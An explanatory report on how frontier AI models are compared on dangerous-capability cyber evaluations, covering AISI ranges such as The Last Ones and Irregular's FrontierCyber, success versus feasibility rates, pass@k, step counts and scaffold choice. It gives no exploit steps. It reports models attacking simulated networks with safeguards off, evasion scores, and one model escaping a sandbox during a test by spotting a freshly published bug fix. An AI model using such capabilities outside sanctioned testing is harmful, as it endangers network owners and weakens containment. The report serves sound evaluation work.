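# Comparing frontier AI models on dangerous-capability tasks: how large gaps are reported and what they mean

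## What do evaluators compare when several models attempt the same hazardous task?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network. The evaluator gives the model a task in a controlled environment and records how far it gets. Governments, independent testers and AI companies run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. They usually publish a new model's result next to those of older or rival models.

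In December 2026, for instance, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest test of its kind that it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the test on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. All three ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the versions available to the public, and this is one of several testing choices that shape such a result.

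*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Explaining uranium enrichment may be impressive, but it doesn't meet this definition because the user would still need centrifuges. A model that can attack a network by itself does meet it, since the user no longer needs a skilled attacker. This is one reason so many of the published comparisons concern cyberattacks.

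### Who runs the tests, and why they compare models

The UK's AISI has tested models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is typical of its work, CAISI judged the Chinese model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The two governments also work together, as in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model.

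Outside government, the research non-profit METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Irregular, a private testing lab, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). AI companies also test their own models and publish the results in model cards or system cards. Outside testers need a company's cooperation to test its closed models, whose parameters it keeps private. AISI sometimes gets a model before its release, and sometimes gets a version with different safeguards from the public one.

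Evaluators compare models partly because company safety policies contain capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as points at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A company can compare a new model's result with that of an older model it has already rated. For example, when OpenAI assessed Astra against its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it reported the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments can also use a series of comparisons to see how fast abilities are growing and to prepare for what comes next.

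AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. The lag between the best closed model and an open one of similar skill is therefore the time network defenders have to prepare.

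### The kinds of task

The earliest cyber tests used multiple-choice questions, as Irregular recounts in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Testers then turned to puzzles from hacking competitions, and later to more realistic scenarios.

The competition puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Each puzzle is self-contained and tests one or a few skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A computer can check the answer, so an evaluator can run dozens of puzzles many times. AISI's "narrow cyber tasks" are of this kind.

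A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, with each step depending on the ones before. A model can be good at every separate skill and still fail to complete the attack. Ranges are expensive to build, so evaluators have few of them. When a designer plants a route through the network, the designer knows in advance that a route exists, but Zero Energy has no planted route.

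Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, tests models in a laboratory on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and sets a goal whose completion it can verify. Some successes reveal a flaw that nobody had reported, which Irregular then has to disclose to the people responsible for the product. Another test of this kind, ExploitBench, uses vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and grades progress across 16 capabilities, according to TechInformed.

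Biology and chemistry tests avoid having a model carry out hazardous work. Evaluators instead ask it questions or have it write a laboratory plan. AISI has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, and it scores written plans for feasibility on a ten-point scale. There is no hidden string to check for, so the score depends on the judgement of an expert or another AI model.

### Four levels of difficulty

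AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The last column shows how many of the 70 tasks in AISI's July 2026 comparison were at each level.

| Level | Human experience it stands for | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
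| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The set has only eight expert tasks, so a single task that one model always solves and its rival never solves shifts the gap between their expert scores by 12.5 percentage points. The labels also describe difficulty for people, and some tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, and vice versa. Similarly, Irregular grades its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

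The levels make it possible to track progress over several years. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI put the best models' success on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. The cyber tasks that models could complete with 50% success would take a human expert under ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months. Models still struggled on ranges. On one with nine flags, AISI published results for the first three, and models increasingly found the easiest of these but rarely the other two.

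Later models have far surpassed these results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### One evaluation, part by part

AISI has published the most detail on a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected internal database and copy out its contents. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

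**Tools and scaffold.** A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and lets it continue. For The Last Ones, AISI used a standard scaffold of this kind with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Changing the scaffold alone can change a score. For the *Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself.

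**Token budget.** AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. A larger budget lets a model keep trying for longer. Because 100 million tokens is far more than a model can process at once, the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The same token budget can cost much more with one model than with another. AISI estimates that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

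The same model does better on some runs than on others, so AISI repeats the exercise, ten times for most recent models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, so a single attempt would probably have failed.

Companies keep improving a model under the same name, so results can depend on which saved version, or checkpoint, was tested. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. That difference could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before. A similar caution applies to Zero Energy, where AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's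 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it, unless the evaluator handles refusals separately. One way is to test a version of the model with its safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some of the narrow tasks, AISI repeated those tasks.

AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes per run and the number of runs that reach the end. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten runs and reached the end in three of them. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

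### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A published score depends on all of these choices. For example, AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated 80% chance of finishing a cyber task that takes a human expert 16 minutes, given AISI's own set-up, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a task similar to those in its collection. The 16-minute figure doesn't mean much if a report omits the token limit or the kind of task.

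A fair comparison changes the model and keeps everything else the same. This is harder with real software because its makers keep patching it. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of its benchmark. Evaluators don't always keep conditions the same. In AISI's April chart for The Last Ones, three models had ten runs each at the full 100 million tokens, several others had only five at that length, and the two oldest models stopped at 10 million. This is a fairly small flaw, and AISI printed the numbers under the chart.

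Published reports often omit the details a reader needs to check a comparison. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, which mostly cover general skills such as coding and mathematics, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not give the number of attempts per task. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard to fix this, after consulting 23 experts. They want every report to state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the tools and scaffold, the resource limits, the number of runs and the scoring method. They wrote the standard for chemistry and biology tests but think it would extend easily to cybersecurity. It covers only reporting, so a report could meet it in full and still describe a poor test.

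Testing models under identical conditions shows which does better under those conditions, but a tight token limit may hold back one model more than another. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit on narrow tasks so that it can compare results across years, though it accepts that the limit understates what recent models can do. Evaluators can instead tune the scaffold and budget to each model until it does its best, which gives a better idea of the danger from a determined user but makes it hard to tell how much of a gap comes from the tuning. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models over a wide range of budgets and comparing generations at equal budgets. It takes less work to change the set-up once and check whether the ranking stays the same. AISI did this in its July comparison of open and closed models by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full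 set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed model.

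## What do feasibility rates, success rates and partial credit each show?

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, and published two scores. The model's success rate, the average share of its attempts that succeeded, was 59%. Its feasibility rate, the share of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once, was nine in ten. Partial credit measures progress in attempts that fall short of the objective, which neither of these rates counts.

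All three scores come from the same record of attempts. Suppose an evaluator gives a model T tasks and n attempts at each, and the model succeeds on cᵢ of its attempts at task i. Then:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

$$\text{feasibility rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } c_i \ge 1}{T}$$

$$\text{partial credit for one attempt} = \frac{\text{steps completed}}{\text{steps in the task}}$$

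Evaluators usually average partial credit over all of a model's attempts, but the units vary. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page gives the fraction of subtasks each model solved in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

The success rate equals the feasibility rate multiplied by the model's average success on the tasks it solved at least once. If the ten scenarios count equally, GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded on about 66% of its attempts at the nine it solved at least once. A new model can beat its predecessor by solving new tasks or by solving the old ones more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and found that newer models had improved in both ways, mostly on the harder tasks. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks,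 depending on the test suite.

### Two meanings of "feasible"

In cyber tests, a task counts as feasible if the model has completed it, but evaluators differ on how many successes they require. Irregular required one success for each of its nine scenarios, while McFadyen and colleagues required two in five attempts, to rule out a single lucky success. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests setting a minimum success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to that minimum.

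The labels can mislead as well. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI tests, includes a hacking benchmark called 3CB that tries several differently worded prompts on each task. According to its *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* page, a task counts as solved if any of the prompts works, and the share of solved tasks is the "overall success rate". This report calls that a feasibility rate. If a reader compared it with another model's average over all attempts, part of the gap would come from the counting rule.

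In biology and chemistry, evaluators judge whether a written plan is feasible. AISI treats a laboratory plan that scores below five out of ten as infeasible because the plan lacks at least one essential component. AISI has also checked selected plans in a real laboratory. A high score means that a person could probably make the plan work. The model doesn't carry out the plan, so these feasibility rates aren't comparable with those for cyber tasks.

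### The chance of at least one success

A model that gets more attempts has more chances to succeed once, so its feasibility rate tends to rise with the number of attempts. This makes it unfair to compare one model's ten attempts with another's five. Evaluators can get around the problem by estimating the chance of at least one success in a fixed number of attempts, k. Programmers call this pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate for a task with n recorded attempts and c successes:

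$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the record, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k failed attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record all failed. The evaluator calculates this for each task and then averages over the tasks.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Using the 30% success rate directly gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut underestimates the chance on average, because it in effect allows the same recorded failure to be picked more than once.

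*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions that limit the standard estimate: attempts are independent, and n is reasonably large compared with k. With the same ten attempts and k = 8, the formula gives 100% simply because only seven attempts failed, so any eight must include a success. The paper mainly addresses a different mistake, counting the test cases within a single attempt as separate attempts. Counting the 32 steps of one run on The Last Ones as 32 attempts would be the same mistake.

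Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the share of problems a model solves. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, its chance of success was 0.5% per attempt, but 100 independent attempts would give it a 39% chance of at least one success.

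### Two models with the same success rate

Models with the same success rate can differ in how many tasks they solve and how reliably they solve them. Suppose model A always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six, while model B solves each of eight tasks half the time and never solves the other two. Both have a success rate of 40%. The table gives the expected number of tasks, out of ten, that each model solves at least once, and the expected number that it solves on every attempt.

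| Attempts per task | A, at least once | B, at least once | A, every time | B, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.75 | 4 | 0.25 |

Model B has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row on a task that it solves half the time. Over five attempts, it solves an average of 8 × 31/32 = 7.75 tasks at least once, nearly twice as many as model A. If a task counted as solved only after at least two successes in five attempts, B's average would be 6.5.

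The shared 40% is not enough to work this out, because the calculation needs each task's own success rate. Putting 40% into the shortcut formula gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 9.2 tasks out of ten, which is more than either model can ever solve. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains more generally that pass@k for a set of tasks is an average of many separate curves, so differences between models can emerge as k grows. With only one task, pass@k gives no information beyond the success rate.

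### When one success is enough

Model B is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can keep trying. According to Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, this applies in cybersecurity when the attacker has many possible targets, a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, and getting caught is unlikely or has few consequences. The main remaining obstacle is then often the cost of trying again, so Irregular proposes another measure, the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones.

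On one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. On another challenge, each run cost $40 and about 4% succeeded, so the average was $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved despite the low success rates. This seems right for a criminal who attacks many weak targets, although the prices come from a test without real defenders.

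When a model scores zero, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success, so Irregular wants them to report how much they spent before they stopped. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of computing is much better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one that the evaluator abandoned after $2.

Reliability matters more when a failed attempt makes later ones harder. If an attacker has only one target and its owners are watching, a failure may alert them or close off the route for good. Model A is then more dangerous, at least on the four tasks it can do.

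An occasional success is also of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, an improved version of Codex, solved 77.5% of the problems when they ran tests to find a correct program among 100 attempts. It solved only 44.5% when they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a person with 100 laboratory plans, one of them workable, may have no way to find the right one.

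### Finished runs and completed steps on The Last Ones

The gap between two models on a cyber range can look very different depending on whether evaluators count finished runs or completed steps. In AISI's April results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and Opus 4.6 finished none, which suggests that the newer model can do something the older one couldn't. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which looks more like a solid improvement than a new ability.

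Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three finished runs with seven unfinished ones. If each finished run counts for all 32 steps, those three contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6, and most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three finished runs.

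In its May post, AISI added a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three runs out of ten, against six for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. AISI had at first reported two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May post doesn't explain the change. An AISI chart reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder shows GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview, at around 22 completed steps.

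### Why steps are not equal units

Going from 16 steps to 22 may be harder or easier than going from 10 to 16. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart divides the 32 steps into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network) to takeover of the whole network. A reconnaissance step adds as much to the average as a step that gives the attacker control of a new machine.

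Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* shows how much the steps of an attack can differ in difficulty. SOLVE+ is a system for rating the difficulty of a whole attack scenario, and Irregular tried it on a ten-step exercise based on the public record of a Russian espionage group. On a scale from 0 to 10, where each point is a roughly exponential rise in difficulty, the hardest step scored 3.4 and another scored 0.8. Irregular publishes a profile of the individual steps alongside the total score, because two scenarios can reach the same total in very different ways.

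The designer also chooses the number of steps. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Each step is therefore worth 14% of the total, compared with 3% on The Last Ones.

The position of a hard step also changes the average number of steps completed, even when the model's ability is the same. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps of a 32-step range and gets past the remaining one half the time, it finishes half of its runs wherever that hard step is. If the hard step comes fifth, the failed runs end after four steps and the average is 18, but if it comes thirtieth, they end after 29 steps and the average is 30.5.

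### Why a stall does not reveal its cause

A step count shows where a model stopped but not why. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have missed something useful several steps earlier. It may also have run out of tokens, since no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million.

Other evaluators have found a similar mix of problems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab that used a different set of ranges, found that models missed hidden parts of their targets and struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in, and that their results varied a lot from run to run. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* article reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix their own errors. An evaluator has to read a run's logs to find out which of these problems occurred.

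A stall also leaves the later steps untested. If a model has to take the steps in order and gets stuck after step 16, it scores nothing for the other 16, which it never tried. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the part that consists of ordinary IT systems. The failure showed a real limit on what the model could do from start to finish, but it was almost no evidence about how the model would do in the industrial part. AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show a weakness in industrial environments, and a month later the newer checkpoint finished the range in three of its ten runs.

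### How a long chain stretches a gap

A model finishes a range only if it gets past every step, so small differences at each step can become a large difference at the end. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of success at each of 32 steps, that the steps are independent, and that the first failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing is p³². The model completes a given step only if it has also succeeded at all the steps before it, so the average number of steps before the first failure is:

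$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

A model with a 0.98 chance of completing each step makes a fifth as many errors per step as one with a 0.90 chance. It is about 15 times as likely to finish the task, but it completes only 2.7 times as many steps. Relative to the fivefold difference in errors, the finishing rate overstates the gap and the step count understates it. In a test with ten runs each, the better model would finish about five times, while the weaker one would have a 71% chance of never finishing. If it never did, a headline could truthfully report that the new model succeeded about half the time and the old one always failed.

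Real ranges don't satisfy these assumptions. One discovery, such as an administrator's password, can make several later steps easy, and an early mistake can make them all fail. A model may fail some steps every time because they are beyond its ability. A failed action doesn't usually end the run, because the model can try again until it runs out of tokens.

The results from The Last Ones don't fit the simple formula very well. If all the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would finish about one run in five, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would finish nearly half. In ten runs each, Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished three. Ten runs are too few to prove much, but a few unusually hard steps late in the attack would produce such a shortfall.

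### Floor and ceiling

A test is at its floor when it is so hard that it can't distinguish between two models. In the table above, a model at 0.80 and a model at 0.90 would most likely both finish none of ten runs, although one completes twice as many steps as the other. The Last Ones was at its floor until April 2026 because no model had finished it before then. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, but one may be closer to doing so than the other.

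Partial credit can help when success rates are near zero. According to Chen and colleagues, APPS, an early coding benchmark, reported the share of tests each program passed because so few programs passed them all. Chen's team avoided that measure themselves. Partial-credit scores can also get stuck near the bottom of their range. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models more tokens on The Last Ones, the number of steps completed eventually levelled off for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be stuck near the bottom of the range, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps.

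A test is at its ceiling when it is so easy that the models' scores barely differ. AISI's narrow cyber tasks include six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

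A score ceiling can make a large improvement look small. On Irregular's short "atomic" challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, so Astra couldn't have gained more than 6 and 15 percentage points, however much better it was. In evasion, the third area, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Both had plenty of room to score higher, so the one-point gap is much better evidence that the models were similar.

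In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on every completed run. The Astra models are clearly ahead of Sol on this network, but because these are the lowest and highest possible scores, they can't be used to rank the Astra models against each other or measure the size of their lead. On a 32-step range like the one in the table, a few runs each from models with per-step success rates of 0.90 and 0.995 could well produce the same pattern.

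## How large are the gaps that evaluators have reported?

Irregular has reported several gaps between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release at the start of September. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of challenges on real software and devices, Sol solved 34 of 226 and Astra solved 86.

Astra therefore solved at least 52 challenges that Sol didn't, and more if Sol solved any that Astra missed. The two totals aren't enough to tell whether it did. Astra also found and exploited several zero-days (flaws that nobody had reported before) that Sol had not identified. At the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's.

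The previous improvement, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, was much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and each success cost about the same with either model, or slightly more with Sol. On these tests, at least, OpenAI's models improved unevenly from one release to the next.

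### Percentage points, ratios and odds ratios

The table shows Irregular's results for Sol and Astra, with each gap expressed in three ways. CyScenarioBench is the set of long attack scenarios, and the atomic challenges are short tasks that each test one skill.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 | 15% | 38% | 23 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
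| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 4.5 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 | 1.06 | infinite |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15 | 1.18 | infinite |
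| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Subtracting one rate from the other gives the gap in percentage points, and dividing gives the ratio. The odds ratio takes one more step. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so for a success rate p they are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio is the new model's odds divided by the old one's:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

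On the Easy challenges, Astra had 63 successes for every 37 failures (odds of 1.70), and Sol had 14 for every 86 (odds of 0.163). Dividing Astra's odds by Sol's gives an odds ratio of about 10.

A writer could accurately report the gap on the Easy challenges as a rise of 49 percentage points, a 4.5-fold rise in the success rate or a tenfold rise in the odds of success. The odds figure is the easiest to misread, because it sounds as if Astra were ten times as likely to succeed. That is impossible when the starting rate is 14%, because it would require a success rate of 140%.

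The choice of measure matters most when the starting points differ. Astra gained 15 percentage points both on the Medium challenges, where its success rate rose from 15% to 30%, and on the atomic challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, where it rose from 85% to 100%. The first gain doubled the success rate but removed only about a sixth of the failures, while the second raised the success rate by less than a fifth but removed all the failures. The ratio of success rates makes any improvement near the ceiling look minor, because a model that starts at 85% can't double its score. The odds ratio avoids this problem by treating successes and failures alike, but it becomes infinite when a model scores 100%.

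Which gap is larger can depend on the measure. Astra leads by 32 percentage points on CyScenarioBench and by 22 on the Hard challenges, but its lead is slightly larger on the Hard challenges when measured as a ratio of success rates.

Adding tasks that neither model can do shrinks the gap in percentage points and the odds ratio, but doesn't change the ratio of solve rates. Suppose that half of the Medium challenges were impossible for both models. On the other half, Sol would have solved 30% and Astra 60%. The ratio of solve rates would still be 2, but the gap would be 30 points instead of 15, and the odds ratio would be 3.5 instead of 2.4. Adding tasks that both models always solve shrinks the gap by every measure.

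None of the three measures is right for every purpose. Percentage points show how many more tasks out of a hundred the new model solves, while odds ratios are better for comparing gaps between tests with different starting points. Readers can work out whichever measure they need from a report that gives both success rates, but not from one that gives only "a tenfold improvement".

### Hard challenges that were easier than Medium ones

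Sol's success rate rose slightly with predicted difficulty from Easy (14%) to Medium (15%) to Hard (17%). Astra did far better on Easy challenges than on any others, but it also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, and this was the only level at which both models' results matched the predicted difficulty.

FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company's staff make these estimates before any model attempts the challenge, based on factors such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the product, and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. After the runs, they check the estimates against what the models managed to do.

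The estimates could be wrong for many challenges or, like AISI's difficulty levels, they could reflect difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. Irregular accepts that any single estimate may be inaccurate and recommends reading the results across the whole suite.

Sol did no better on the Easy challenges than on the Hard ones, so the odds ratios of 10 on Easy and 3 on Hard don't necessarily mean that Astra's advantage shrinks as problems get harder. The Easy band may instead contain many challenges that require some skill Astra has and Sol lacks. The success rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

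Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. Based on the predicted difficulty bands, Sol and Astra would tie, because both solved some Hard challenges and no Elite ones. They would still tie if reaching a band required a success rate of at least 10%. A comparison that reported only the highest band reached would show no gap between them, even though one solved 34 challenges and the other 86.

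### Two sets of scores for the older model

Irregular has published two different sets of scores for Sol, one in its original assessment of the model and one in its comparison with Astra. The size of Astra's lead depends on which set a reader uses.

| Test | Sol, original assessment | Sol, comparison with Astra | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
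| CyScenarioBench | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra's success rate on FrontierCyber is 3.9 times Sol's original score and 2.5 times Sol's later one. In evasion, Astra's score is four points worse than Sol's original score and one point better than the later one.

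The later scores are fairer to compare because Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, which fixes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Irregular says the tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise, people might publish some of the software's flaws between the two tests.

In one challenge, Irregular asked Sol to run code outside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain programs. Sol looked through the software's public code and noticed a bug fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, and Sol completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. A model tested a day earlier wouldn't have had this clue.

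Newly published flaws and the larger set of challenges might help explain why Sol's FrontierCyber score went up, but they can't explain why its atomic scores went down by four to six points in all three areas. The cause could be luck or some change in the tasks or settings. The same model's score moved by about five points between two assessments by the same company, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of that size. The one-point gap in evasion is much smaller than that, while the gaps on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench are far larger.

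Astra solved a larger share of the CyScenarioBench scenarios than Sol and solved them more reliably, although the set changed slightly between the two assessments. Sol originally solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once. It averaged 28% over all attempts, so it must have succeeded on about 44% of its attempts at those seven. Astra solved nine of ten at least once and succeeded on about 66% of its attempts at those nine.

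On the atomic challenges, however, Sol originally solved all 22 medium and hard ones at least once, as did GPT-5.5, while Astra solved only 20. Astra scored 100% in the other two areas, so both of its misses must have been in evasion. If all three models faced the same 22 challenges, Astra failed two that both of its predecessors had solved at least once. That could be bad luck, but it is further evidence that Astra was no better at evading detection.

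### Reporting only the best scaffold

In its assessment of Sol, Irregular says that it tests each model on FrontierCyber with more than one scaffold and reports the success rate of the best one. Irregular doesn't repeat this in its assessment of Astra, but it presumably used the same method.

Like any tuning to each model, this gives a better idea of the danger but makes the models harder to compare. The invented figures below show how much it could hide.

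| | Older model | Newer model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold X | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Scaffold Y | 12% | 30% | 18 |
| Best scaffold for each | 15% | 30% | 15 |

The newer model's lead is twice as large with one scaffold as with the other, but the last row alone doesn't show this.

Picking the best result also inflates scores by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries three equally good scaffolds on 60 equally hard challenges, giving each scaffold one attempt per challenge. If an older model has a 15% chance of success on every attempt, the best of its three scores will average about 19%. For a newer model with a 30% chance, the best of three will average about 35%. If both models get three scaffolds, the gap between them grows only from 15 points to about 16. If the older model gets one scaffold and the newer one gets three, the gap grows to about 20 points.

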